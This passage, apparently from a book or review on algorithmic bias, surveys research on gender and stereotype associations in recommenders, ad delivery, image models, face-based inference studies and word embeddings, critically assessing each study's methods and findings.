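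Later studies of personality prediction reported different levels of accuracy. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, found that predictions from likes correlated with people's questionnaire answers at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for judgments by their friends. Azucar, Marengo and Settanni (2018) reviewed many studies in *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* and found lower average correlations, between 0.29 and 0.40. Even a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation between people, so predictions about individuals can still rely heavily on group averages. Chatbots can make comparable guesses from what users type.

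Recommender systems routinely build such profiles. In a common design, the system gives every user and every film a short list of numbers. To predict how much a user will like a film, it multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. Training adjusts both lists until the predictions fit past ratings. Nobody decides what each number stands for, but if men and women in the data tend to rate certain films differently, numbers that track gender will reduce the prediction error.

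Weinsberg, Bhagat and colleagues (2012) showed in *BlurMe* that a recommender system could infer users' gender with high accuracy from film ratings alone if a small number of other users had disclosed theirs. In *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022) found that a newer neural recommender also contained information about users' gender. They report that extra training made gender much harder to recover but made the recommendations slightly worse.

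Whether this leads to stereotyping depends on how much data the system has about the individual. Someone who has rated 500 films gets recommendations that mostly reflect those ratings. A new user who has rated three gets recommendations close to the average for people who gave similar ratings, which is another example of shrinkage. If that user is a woman who has rated two romantic comedies and a thriller, the system may offer more romantic comedies than she would choose. Her clicks depend on what she is shown, so the first recommendations can influence the data that would otherwise correct them.

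### Who sees an advert

Advertising platforms make similar predictions when they decide who sees an advert for a job or a home. An advertiser chooses an audience and a budget, but the platform chooses which members of that audience see the advert. For each free slot, it runs an auction based on the advertisers' bids and the platform's prediction of how likely the person is to respond.

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of this step in *Discrimination through optimization* by buying job adverts on Facebook with identical targeting and comparing who received them. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% White for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs.

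People's reactions to the adverts could have caused the skew, if men clicked on lumber jobs and the platform learned from the clicks. To rule this out, the researchers made some images almost transparent, so that people would see a blank square but software could still read the picture. Delivery remained skewed, so the platform must have been analysing the images and predicting who would find them relevant.

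Skewed delivery can also arise without any association between a group and a job. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) studied an advert for careers in science and technology that was meant to reach men and women equally. Fewer women saw it because advertisers of other products pay more to reach young women, and the system sought the cheapest views. The outcome looks the same as if the platform had learned to associate science with men, but changing the relevance predictions would not correct a skew caused by price.

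*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested whether differences in qualifications could explain skewed ad delivery by comparing adverts for jobs with the same requirements. One pair offered delivery work for Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and for Instacart, whose drivers are more often women. On Facebook, the Domino's advert reached a higher share of men than the Instacart one did. Qualifications can't explain that difference, since both jobs need much the same skills. The study found no such skew on LinkedIn, so placing adverts automatically doesn't inevitably produce it.

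In 2022 Meta, Facebook's owner, settled a case with the US Department of Justice over housing adverts. It agreed to build a system that compares the people who see an advert with the eligible audience and adjusts delivery to make the two more alike. Meta began using it for housing in 2023 and said it would extend it to jobs and credit, but did not include education. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann paired public university adverts with for-profit college adverts and found that Meta delivered the for-profit ones to an audience with a higher share of Black users. Some of those colleges had a record of misleading their students, so the likely harm comes from seeing the adverts rather than missing them.

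## Inference from photographs and faces

A photograph often shows a person's gender, approximate age and skin colour, along with their clothes and surroundings. A model that learns which of these tend to appear together can link men with offices even if nobody has labelled the men or the offices.

### How pictures teach associations

Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, examined two models trained on ImageNet, a set of about 1.2 million web pictures, without its labels. One model, iGPT, shrinks each picture to 32 by 32 pixels and learns to predict each pixel from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. If most men in the training pictures wear suits, the model will make smaller errors by predicting a dark jacket below a man's face. Its representation of a man's face therefore comes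 to contain information about suits.

The other model, SimCLRv2, makes two altered copies of each picture by cropping, recolouring and blurring it, and learns to give the copies similar representations. One crop may show a woman's face and the other the kitchen behind her. If women appear in kitchens more often than men do, training will tend to make the model's representations of women and kitchens more similar. *A Study on the Distribution of Social Biases in Self Supervised* (2022) points out that learning without labels avoids biased labels, but the pictures can still be biased. The collections are often too large for anyone to check.

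Models such as CLIP learn from pictures with captions, usually hundreds of millions of pairs. Training makes each picture's representation more similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of the other captions in the same batch. Suppose a batch includes a photograph of a woman with the caption "a nurse at work" and one of a man with the caption "an engineer at work". A uniform or a hard hat would help the model match them, and so would the person's gender if most nurses in the data are women. The model can then place a photograph of a woman in ordinary clothes closer to the word "nurse" than one of a man in the same clothes.

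### Association tests with pictures

Steed and Caliskan measured such links by adapting to pictures the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares how close sets of words lie to each other. To test the link between gender and careers, they used 40 pictures of men, 40 of women, 21 of career themes and 21 of family themes. They calculated how much more similar each person's picture was to the career pictures than to the family pictures, then compared the averages for men and women. They chose family pictures with equal numbers of men and women so that the gender of the people shown would not skew the result.

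The table shows some of the effect sizes alongside those from the human Implicit Association Test (IAT). A positive number means the association runs in the direction stated. An asterisk marks a model result that would arise less than 5% of the time if the researchers shuffled the pictures between the two groups at random. Only the directions are comparable between people and models, not the sizes.

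| Association | People | iGPT | SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 1.35 | 0.34 | 1.69* |
| Men with careers, women with family | 1.10 | 0.62* | 0.74* |
| Men with science, women with liberal arts | 0.93 | 0.44* | −0.10 |
| White people with tools, Black people with weapons | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.38* |
| Light skin pleasant, dark skin unpleasant | 0.73 | 1.26* | −0.19 |
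| Thin people pleasant, fat people unpleasant | 1.83 | 1.67* | −0.30 |
| White people pleasant, Black people unpleasant | 0.86 | −0.62 | −0.57 |

Steed and Caliskan ran 15 such tests on each of two models. In eight of the tests, at least one model showed the human pattern. They used a lenient significance threshold of 10%, but all eight also pass the usual 5% threshold in at least one model. Ten of the 30 results pass the 5% threshold, where chance alone would produce one or two.

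Both models learned from the same pictures, yet iGPT strongly linked light skin with pleasantness and SimCLRv2 didn't, so the training method or the network's design must matter too. The choice of test pictures also matters. The race test in the last row used only six pictures per group. When the researchers collected 40 per group, iGPT linked White people with pleasantness after all, with an effect size of 1.16.

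The researchers also gave iGPT ten artificial faces, cropped at the neck, and had it complete each picture eight times. It put women in a bikini or low-cut top in 52.5% of their completed pictures. It showed men shirtless or in a low-cut top in 7.5% of theirs, and in a suit or other career clothes in 42.5%. The sample is small, but the test shows that the associations affect what the model produces.

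Steed and Caliskan's explanation rests partly on counts from OpenImages, a collection similar to ImageNet. Women in OpenImages are more often pictured in a home or hotel, and men in industrial or construction scenes. Steed and Caliskan didn't count which objects appear with which groups in ImageNet itself. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) provides more direct evidence for models that learn from captions. It found that the training data predicted the bias in a model's representations, and that this bias correlated with performance on later tasks. Earlier work had suggested that models with larger training sets tend to be less biased, but it covered only a few biases, model designs and datasets.

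### Younger women, older men

A model can learn an association accurately from pictures that misrepresent the population. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) looked for this problem in how pictures show age, which is easier to check than most stereotyped traits. US census data show no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce, but women were younger than men in nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Some of the Google images came from a 2024 paper in *Nature*, one of a body of studies finding that online text and images exaggerate the presence of men.

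Make-up and photo filters might mislead people who judge age by eye, so the researchers also used pictures of celebrities whose ages were on record. Women were 6.5 years younger than men on IMDb and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. This probably reflects whom the entertainment industry hires and promotes. For ordinary jobs, the researchers could compare the images with the census only by industry, because the census figures don't break down each occupation by both age and gender. In sales, women were older than men in every census year they checked, but Google Images showed the men as older.

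In an experiment with 459 Americans, some participants searched Google for a picture of someone in a given occupation and then estimated the average age of people who do that job. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples or guitars, before estimating. Participants who chose a picture of a woman gave estimates 1.75 years lower than the control group's, and those who chose a man went 0.64 years higher. They answered straight after seeing the picture, so the effect may not last.

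Guilbeault and colleagues found the same link between women and youth in text. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, social categories more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with old age (a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 categories). Eight other language models showed similar patterns. In June 2024 the researchers asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, to write 34,560 résumés for applicants with male or female names in 54 occupations. The women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 years less experience.

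When ChatGPT then scored the résumés, it gave higher scores to older applicants, and age helped men more than women. Young women scored higher than young men, so the model wasn't uniformly biased against women. An employer couldn't easily defend such scores as reflecting true group averages, because the census shows no general age gap between women and men.

### Criminality from identity photographs

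Some researchers have trained models to infer character or sexual orientation from the face alone. *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) reprints a well-known attempt with a reply to its critics. Wu and Zhang collected 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55 without beards or scars. Of the 730 "criminals", 330 were wanted suspects whose pictures the police had published, and a city police department supplied the rest. They took the other 1,126 photographs from the internet. They cropped every picture to the face, removed the colour and evened out the brightness.

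Wu and Zhang's best model, a neural network, classified 89.5% of the men correctly. They reported that the criminals had a more curved upper lip, eyes slightly closer together and a smaller angle between the nose tip and the corners of the mouth. They had expected criminals to be easy to recognise if faces reveal innate traits, because they thought crime takes "a host of abnormal (outlier) personal traits". In their reply, they denied having inferred causation from correlation.

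Wu and Zhang checked the result by giving the photographs random labels, and no model then did better than chance. This is good evidence that the original model wasn't just memorising noise. It doesn't rule out a confounder, because any difference between police files and company websites would correlate with the real labels but not with random ones. Wu and Zhang also added visual noise to hide traces of particular cameras, and the network still reached 77%, but this noise wouldn't hide a facial expression.

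Most of the non-criminals' pictures were taken for the websites of organisations such as law firms and estate agents, where people have a reason to look friendly. A slight smile widens the mouth and flattens the upper lip, which would produce two of the three reported differences. Wu and Zhang reply that they excluded obvious smiles and that their Chinese students saw no smiles, though the students found the non-criminals more relaxed. They concede that they couldn't control for social class and that accuracy would probably fall if they did. They also call it a serious oversight to have treated a court conviction as the truth. *The Criminality From Face Illusion* (2020) examines this study and another that claimed 97% accuracy, and attributes the results to poor experimental design that let irrelevant factors vary with the label.

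Even by Wu and Zhang's own figures, the model would be useless for finding criminals because most of the men it flagged would be false alarms, as with the predictions of sexual orientation from Facebook likes. They put China's crime rate at 0.36% and calculate that a flagged man would have only about a 4% chance of being a criminal.

### Sexual orientation from dating photographs

In 2018 Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang published a study that used more than 35,000 photographs of White Americans from a dating website to predict sexual orientation. An existing face-recognition network turned each face into a list of numbers, and a simpler model used those numbers to predict whether the person was gay or straight. Given one photograph each of a gay person and a straight person, the model correctly identified which was gay 81% of the time for men and 71% for women. With five photographs of each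 person, the figures rose to 91% and 83%.

In *Author Note*, a reply to critics last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang say gay men's faces tended to have narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than straight men's, and lesbians' faces tended to be more masculine than straight women's. This fits a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the face. They say their study wasn't designed to test the theory, but they count the agreement as support for their results.

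In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell argue that a model that inferred sexual orientation from photographs mostly detected how people present themselves. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance and habits. Straight women wore more eyeshadow than lesbians. Gay men and women wore glasses more often than straight people, and more of them liked how they looked in glasses. Among men under 31, straight men were 75% more likely to have a beard, goatee or moustache. The answers to seven questions, about topics such as make-up, hair length and working outdoors, identified the lesbian in a pair of women 70% of the time, almost as often as the model did from a single photograph.

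Camera angle could account for the differences in face shape. Photographing a face from slightly below makes the chin look larger and the nose and forehead smaller. If straight men tend to hold the camera low and straight women tend to hold it high, while gay people hold it level, the average faces will differ in the way Kosinski and Wang describe. The survey shows that presentation could carry enough information to explain the result for women. It doesn't show that the model used that information, because the survey and the photographs came from different people.

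Kosinski and Wang accept that grooming differs between gay and straight people but think face shape matters too. They argue that the network was built to recognise the same person in different pictures, so its output should not depend on passing details. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite tests in which the same network's output still showed whether someone was smiling or which way they were facing. Kosinski and Wang also report that the outline of the face alone gave over 70% accuracy for men and over 60% for women. Using only the outline rules out the effect of eyeshadow and glasses, but a low camera changes the outline as well. Their model also worked on Facebook profile pictures, but people choose those for themselves too. In an earlier study, human judges' accuracy at identifying gay men from Facebook pictures fell from 58% to 52% when friends had posted the pictures.

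Kosinski and Wang list Dawei Wang's *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022) as a successful replication, but it also supports their critics. Dawei Wang covered up dating photographs until only a thin border of background remained, and the border still predicted sexual orientation better than chance. Three numbers giving the overall brightness of the red, green and blue in a picture also predicted it better than chance. The photographs therefore carry signals other than facial structure that a model could use, though this doesn't prove that structure contributes nothing.

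Kosinski and Wang's argument about privacy is stronger. A government that wanted to identify gay men wouldn't care whether a model relied on the shape of their jaws or on their glasses, and people can't easily hide habits they aren't aware of.

### Personality and pay

Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, used an existing algorithm to estimate five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) from the LinkedIn photographs of 96,000 MBA graduates. The estimates predicted the rank of the graduates' business schools, their pay and their career progress about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background did. The estimates were only weakly related to test scores.

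The researchers suggest that genes and hormones may shape both the face and the personality, and that the way others see people may reinforce certain traits, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where two of them teach. Gizmodo called the work "AI phrenology", after the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the skull, and noted that investigations had found commercial personality tools extremely unreliable. According to Briefly's *AI face analysis used to predict MBA pay, researchers claim*, critics had already put the 2020 paper behind the algorithm on a list of "ML-laundered" research.

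The algorithm could predict pay without measuring personality. Recruiters see faces too, and if they favour people who look confident, a score for looking confident will predict pay whatever those people's actual personalities. Successful graduates may also be able to afford better photographs. An employer who screened applicants with the score could then be repeating other employers' prejudices while appearing to assess personality. The paper's earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), described the measure as suitable for wide adoption in hiring but also raised ethical concerns. The 2026 abstract omits that recommendation but still raises the concerns.

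### Separating the face from the photograph

To test whether facial structure itself predicts group membership, researchers would have to take the photographs themselves, with the same camera, distance, angle and lighting for everyone. Participants would need neutral expressions, no make-up or glasses, and covered hair, and the photographer shouldn't know which group they belong to. It would also help to photograph some people several times, in different styles and from different angles. If one person's score changes a lot between pictures, the model is relying on styling or camera angle.

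A study that compares the faces of convicts and non-convicts has to draw both groups from the same population, even if all the photographs are taken under the same conditions. If the convicts' photographs come from police files and the others come from company websites, the groups will differ in social class. The label must also not depend on the face, as a conviction does if juries distrust certain faces.

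Even a well-designed study could find a link between face and character without showing what causes it. Kosinski and Wang list three possibilities: character may affect the face over time, the face may affect character through how other people respond to it, or something else, such as hormones, may affect both.

### Which mistakes people find harmful

Ordinary image software also makes stereotyped mistakes, such as detecting an oven in a picture of a woman when there isn't one. Wang and colleagues found in a survey that people attach gender stereotypes to relatively few everyday objects. In experiments on how such errors affect people, they also showed 600 participants a made-up page of photo search results. Some participants saw women wrongly labelled with ovens, others saw men wrongly labelled with ovens, and the rest saw women wrongly labelled with bowls, which carry no strong stereotype.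 The researchers found no significant differences in the participants' later beliefs about women, their attitudes or the way they tagged new pictures. However, participants saw only one page of results, so the study couldn't detect effects that build up over years.

Another 100 participants rated how personally harmful they found different errors on a scale from 0 to 9. Women rated errors that matched a stereotype about 1.1 points higher than neutral ones, while men's ratings differed by 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

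In a further experiment, 300 people rated how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed various errors made them feel. Women reacted more strongly to errors that matched stereotypes, such as a skirt wrongly detected on a woman, while men reacted more strongly to errors that went against stereotypes, such as a skirt wrongly detected on a man. Men showed this difference only for things people wear, and rated the two kinds of error about the same for other objects, such as trucks and wine glasses.

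Wang and colleagues suggest that men's discomfort may come from feeling that their masculinity is threatened, or from hostility to transgender people. They therefore argue that developers shouldn't simply minimise whatever people report as harmful. If software required more evidence before detecting a skirt on a man, it would upset fewer men but also miss more men who are wearing skirts.

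## How word counts become associations between word vectors

A program can learn word vectors, also called word embeddings, just by recording which words occur near each other in a large body of text. Nobody supplies definitions or labels the words that refer to people, so any link the program learns between "nurse" and "she" comes from how writers use the two words.

### Counting neighbours

Two words co-occur when one falls within a fixed distance of the other. In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, Levy and Goldberg (2014) counted the two words on each side of every word in the English Wikipedia, which was about 1.5 billion words long. After they dropped words that appeared fewer than 100 times, 189,533 distinct words remained. A table with a row for each word and a column for each possible neighbour would have about 36 billion cells, most of them zero. Each row is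 already a very long word vector. Linguists call the idea that words with similar rows tend to have similar meanings the distributional hypothesis.

Raw counts can mislead because some words are common everywhere. Suppose a text contains a million pairs of a word and a neighbour. "Nurse" is the word in 1,000 of them, and the neighbour is "she" in 10,000 and "he" in 20,000. If the words were in random order, "nurse" would have "she" as its neighbour about 10 times and "he" about 20 times. Suppose the actual counts are 30 and 20. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the actual frequency divided by the frequency expected by chance:

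PMI(word, neighbour) = log [P(word, neighbour) / (P(word) × P(neighbour))]

For "nurse" and "she" this is log 3, or about 1.1, and for "nurse" and "he" it is log 1, or 0. Relative to how common each pronoun is, "nurse" therefore occurs near "she" three times as often as near "he", whereas the raw counts of 30 and 20 differ only by a factor of 1.5.

### Compressing the table

Skip-gram, the best-known method in the 2013 word2vec software, never builds this table. It gives each word a word vector and a context vector, both short lists of numbers, and uses the context vector when the word appears as a neighbour. It scores a pair of words by the inner product of one's word vector and the other's context vector, the same multiply-and-add calculation that recommender systems use for users and films.

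Training turns the text into a yes-or-no problem. For every real pair, the program makes k fake ones by combining the word with randomly chosen neighbours, and the model learns to tell real pairs from fake ones. With k = 5, the example text supplies 30 real pairs of "nurse" and "she" and about 50 fake ones. The best prediction for such a pair is the proportion that are real, 30 out of 80. Skip-gram's inner product stands for the log of the odds, so its ideal value is log (30/50), or −0.51. For "he" there are 20 real pairs and about 100 fake ones, which gives log (20/100), or −1.61. The difference is 1.1 again. Levy and Goldberg proved that this holds in general:

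word vector · context vector = PMI − log k

GloVe, the other widely used method, fits the logarithms of the counts directly and learns an extra number for each word. *Why So Down?* (2019) cites evidence that these numbers closely track each word's frequency, so GloVe in effect compresses a variant of the same PMI table.

The equation is exact only if the vectors are long enough to reproduce every cell of the table, which researchers call perfect reconstruction. Vectors of a few hundred numbers are too short. In Levy and Goldberg's tests with k = 5, skip-gram's score on its training objective was 39% away from the optimum with 100 numbers per word and 7% away with 1,000. Training penalizes errors on rare pairs less than errors on frequent ones.

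### A position between "he" and "she"

Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how close two word vectors are. It is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the inner product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

A high similarity between "nurse" and "she" isn't evidence of a stereotype by itself, because "nurse" is also fairly similar to "he". All three words refer to people. The difference between the two similarities is more informative. Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives an arrow that runs from one to the other, and any word has a position along it:

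position = word vector · (she − he) / length of (she − he)

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, call this the relational inner product association. They propose it as a replacement for WEAT, which they argue overestimates bias. Its main advantage is that researchers can also calculate what the position would be if the vectors reproduced the counts perfectly.

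Under perfect reconstruction, the inner product of "nurse" with the context vector for "she" is PMI(nurse, she) − log k, and likewise for "he". Subtracting one from the other removes log k and leaves the log ratio of 1.1. This result uses context vectors, but the arrow uses word vectors. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that the two kinds are proportional when reconstruction is perfect and analogies hold exactly, and they assume that the multiple is 1, which is roughly what researchers find in practice. Therefore:

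expected position = log [P(word | she) / P(word | he)] / length of (she − he)

The length of the arrow also follows from the counts, because words that occur together less often lie further apart:

length² = −[PMI(she, he) + log P(she, he)] + α

Here α is a negative constant, estimated at −1. If the expression in brackets were −10, the squared length would be 9 and the length 3. "Nurse" would then be 1.1/3, or about 0.37, towards the "she" end. A word equally likely to appear near either pronoun would be at 0.

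### The gender direction

A single pair of words is an unreliable guide to gender. "Man" can be an exclamation or a verb, and lawmakers can "grandfather" a regulation, a sense that "grandmother" lacks. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, therefore combined ten pairs, including she–he, daughter–son and Mary–John. They calculated the difference between the two word vectors in each pair, and found that one direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences, far more than any other. They called it the gender direction and removed it from the vectors of words that they thought should be neutral.

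"Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" mostly used 300-number vectors that word2vec had learned from Google News articles. On a line between "she" and "he", the occupations closest to the "she" end included "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and those closest to the "he" end included "maestro", "skipper" and "protege". Ten American crowd workers rated each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the occupations' positions on the line, so the vectors partly matched what people recognise as stereotypes. The positions also had a correlation of 0.81 with those from GloVe vectors trained on web pages, so it is unlikely that one newspaper style or one training method produced the pattern.

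Gender associations are harder to measure in languages with grammatical gender. In Spanish, the word for moon is feminine and the word for sun is masculine, and articles and adjectives agree with them. Xiao and Li (2026) point out in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* that language models for Spanish and French therefore mix grammatical gender with social associations. A Spanish noun's position along a gender direction may reflect only the article used with it.

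### What the analogies show

Word vectors became famous for solving analogies by arithmetic. To complete "man is to king as woman is to …", a program subtracts the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", adds the vector for "woman" and looks for the word nearest the result, typically "queen". Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the same procedure completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to …" with "homemaker".

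They also had a program generate word pairs from "she" and "he", without choosing occupations by hand. It scored each pair by the cosine between the difference of its two word vectors and the difference of the vectors for "she" and "he", ignoring pairs whose vectors were more than a distance of 1 apart. Ten crowd workers then judged whether each of 150 pairs made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. At least five of the ten rated 72 pairs as appropriate for the genders, such as queen–king, and 29, nearly a fifth of the total, as stereotypes, such as sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon.

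Standard software for word-vector arithmetic excludes the words in the question from its answers, so it cannot return "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor", however neutral the vectors are. The best-known examples do not reveal this flaw. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, removed the exclusion and reran those examples on the Google News vectors.

| Question | Question words forbidden | Question words allowed |
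|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor, she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer, woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

These results don't show that the vectors are unbiased either. When Nissim and colleagues let the program return words from the question, it also completed "man is to king as woman is to" with "king", and its accuracy on a standard set of analogies fell from 0.74 to 0.21. The step from "man" to "woman" is short compared with the gaps between most words, so adding it to "doctor" or "king" usually leads back to the starting word. Getting "doctor" back is therefore poor evidence of neutrality, just as getting "nurse" when question words are excluded is poor evidence of a strong stereotype.

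The pair-generating program similarly cannot pair a word with itself, because identical words have no difference to compare with she–he. Its results also depend on arbitrary settings. With the original 50,000-word vocabulary, it gave "midwife" as the female counterpart to a male "doctor". Lowering the distance limit from 1 to 0.8 changed this to "doctors", and doubling the vocabulary changed it to "gynecologist", which was just outside the original vocabulary.

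Researchers who expect bias can also find it too easily. Nissim and colleagues describe how Manzini and colleagues accidentally ran a query backwards in 2019 and reported an analogy that linked Black people with "criminal" and White people with "police". The vectors had produced the opposite pairing. Manzini and colleagues corrected the mistake in later versions of their paper.

Nissim and colleagues still think that word vectors contain human biases, but they consider analogies a poor way to detect them. Measuring a word's position along the gender direction avoids the main problem, because it doesn't require searching for a fourth word and so needs no rule about which words can be the answer.

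### How the vectors compare with the text

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether skip-gram exaggerates gender associations. They trained vectors on Wikipedia and compared each word's actual position with the position expected from the counts, averaged over ten gender pairs. The table gives the average distance from neutral for three sets of words, ignoring whether a word leaned male or female.

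| Words | Expected from the text | In the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 200 neutral words | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| 68 stereotyped words | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 164 words gendered by definition | 0.231 | 0.522 |

The neutral words hardly changed, while the average for stereotyped words rose by more than three-quarters. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen" and "dad", moved even more. Individual words varied widely. Negative numbers indicate a female association and positive numbers a male one. "Nurse" went from −0.190 in the text to −1.047 in the vectors, and "housekeeper" from −0.132 to −0.927. "Architect" went from slightly female to slightly male. "Doctor", the usual example of a male stereotype, leaned slightly female in the text and became more neutral in the vectors (−0.135 to −0.059).

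A poor estimate of α or the other constants used to calculate the expected positions would shift all three averages in roughly the same proportion, so it couldn't easily explain why only two of them rose. The choice of words is a more serious weakness. The stereotyped words came from the Bolukbasi analogies, so researchers had found them by looking for gendered words in another set of vectors. Such words are likely to be strongly gendered in new vectors too, so the average rise may be smaller for stereotyped words chosen another way.

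### Why "nurse" moves so far

Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to shared contexts. Two words' vectors can end up close together because the words often occur near each other, or because they occur near the same other words, which is why "Toronto" and "Melbourne" are close. Similarly, the vector for "nurse" can move towards the vector for "she" without the two words appearing side by side, if both occur near similar words.

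Compression strengthens this effect. Suppose a PMI table contains three words and three neighbours, and every score is 1 except the score for "nurse" and "she", which is 0.2. The program can keep only one number for each word and one for each neighbour, and has to recreate each score by multiplying the two. The table shows the scores before and after the compression that gives the smallest total squared error.

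| | she | ward | maternity |
|---|---|---|---|
| midwife | 1 → 0.83 | 1 → 1.07 | 1 → 1.07 |
| matron | 1 → 0.83 | 1 → 1.07 | 1 → 1.07 |
| nurse | 0.2 → 0.64 | 1 → 0.83 | 1 → 0.83 |

The score for "nurse" and "she" more than triples from the text to the vectors, although the text contains no extra sentences with both words. "Nurse" shares many of its other neighbours with "midwife" and "matron", and with so few numbers available, the simplest solution is to represent it much like them. Neutral words don't consistently share contexts with one gender, so compression doesn't consistently push them towards one. It may even remove chance associations in the counts, which could explain why the score for "ballpark" fell from 0.254 in the text to 0.050 in the vectors.

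Gender can link two words in this way even when neither refers to a man or a woman. In the Google News vectors, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football". Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender direction from "receptionist" and "softball" and calculated that this direction accounted for 67% of their similarity.

Whether the vectors exaggerate associations in the text depends on what counts as an association. Ethayarajh and colleagues count only direct co-occurrence with gendered words, which can mislead. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that writers use "male nurse" several times more often than "female nurse", presumably because they mention a nurse's sex mainly when it is unusual. Counting those phrases alone would suggest that nursing is a male job. The text also contains indirect evidence, in the contexts that words share, which can correct for such habits. The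 safest conclusion is that skip-gram amplifies the direct link between "nurse" and female words, and that some of the increase comes from indirect evidence that the direct counts miss.

### Which patterns the model learns first

*Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) describes what compression keeps, using a simplified version of word2vec whose training can be solved exactly. Instead of PMI, the target for each word pair is the actual frequency minus the expected frequency, divided by the average of the two. For "nurse" and "she", with 30 actual pairs and 10 expected, this gives 20/20, or 1, close to the PMI of 1.1. A pair that never occurs scores −2, whereas its PMI is minus infinity.

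This simplified model learns one direction at a time, starting with the pattern that accounts for most of the table. A pattern half as strong as another takes roughly twice as long to emerge. The weaker patterns are missing if training stops before the model learns them or if the vectors have too few dimensions to hold them. On Wikipedia, the three strongest directions corresponded to biography, government and geography. Later ones included warfare, and by about the hundredth the researchers could no longer see a clear theme.

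The theory relies on simplifying assumptions, such as identical word and context vectors, but the directions it predicts closely matched those of ordinary word2vec. The simplified model scored 65.1% on a standard analogy test, compared with 68.0% for word2vec. Compressing the PMI table directly, with equal weight on every cell, scored only 8.4%, because most of the capacity went to fitting the very large negative scores of rare pairs.

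Karkada and colleagues found that the difference between paired words, such as "man" and "woman", typically consists of a few strong directions plus noise from many weaker ones. None of the strongest directions represented gender alone. As the model learns more directions, it first captures more of the difference that the pairs share and then adds mostly noise. If the strong directions that make up gender also represent broad topics, a word could move towards the female end because of the topics it appears in. This would fit the shared-context explanation, but the study did not test it on stereotyped words.

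Models don't always learn patterns in this order. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to models that predict the next word, as large language models do. In one simplified example, the model learned all its patterns at the same time once the researchers changed how heavily training weighted different errors.

Further work suggests that these patterns don't depend on any particular set of sentences. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) models each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or royal, each of which independently affects which words appear near it. PMI is then a sum with one term for each attribute. Changing only the feminine attribute therefore shifts every word's vector by the same amount, which is why king − man + woman gives "queen" in the model.

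They then set the scores of all direct pairs, such as king–queen and man–woman, to zero. With eight attributes, the table has 256 words and 65,536 cells, and this change affects only 256 cells, or 0.4%. The other cells still contain the difference between masculine and feminine words. The researchers made the same kind of change to real Wikipedia counts, and accuracy on the analogies barely fell.

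*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) found similar robustness in the vectors for the names of the months, which form a circle in calendar order. The circle survived in vectors of moderate length after the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because the use of many other words also varies with the season. Their theory's predictions for the shape also matched representations inside large language models.

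Neither experiment deleted sentences about stereotypes. But if the position of the vector for "nurse" depends mainly on shared contexts, removing every sentence in which "nurse" appears near "she" would probably leave much of the association between the two words in place.

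## Tests of human biases in word vectors and what they measure

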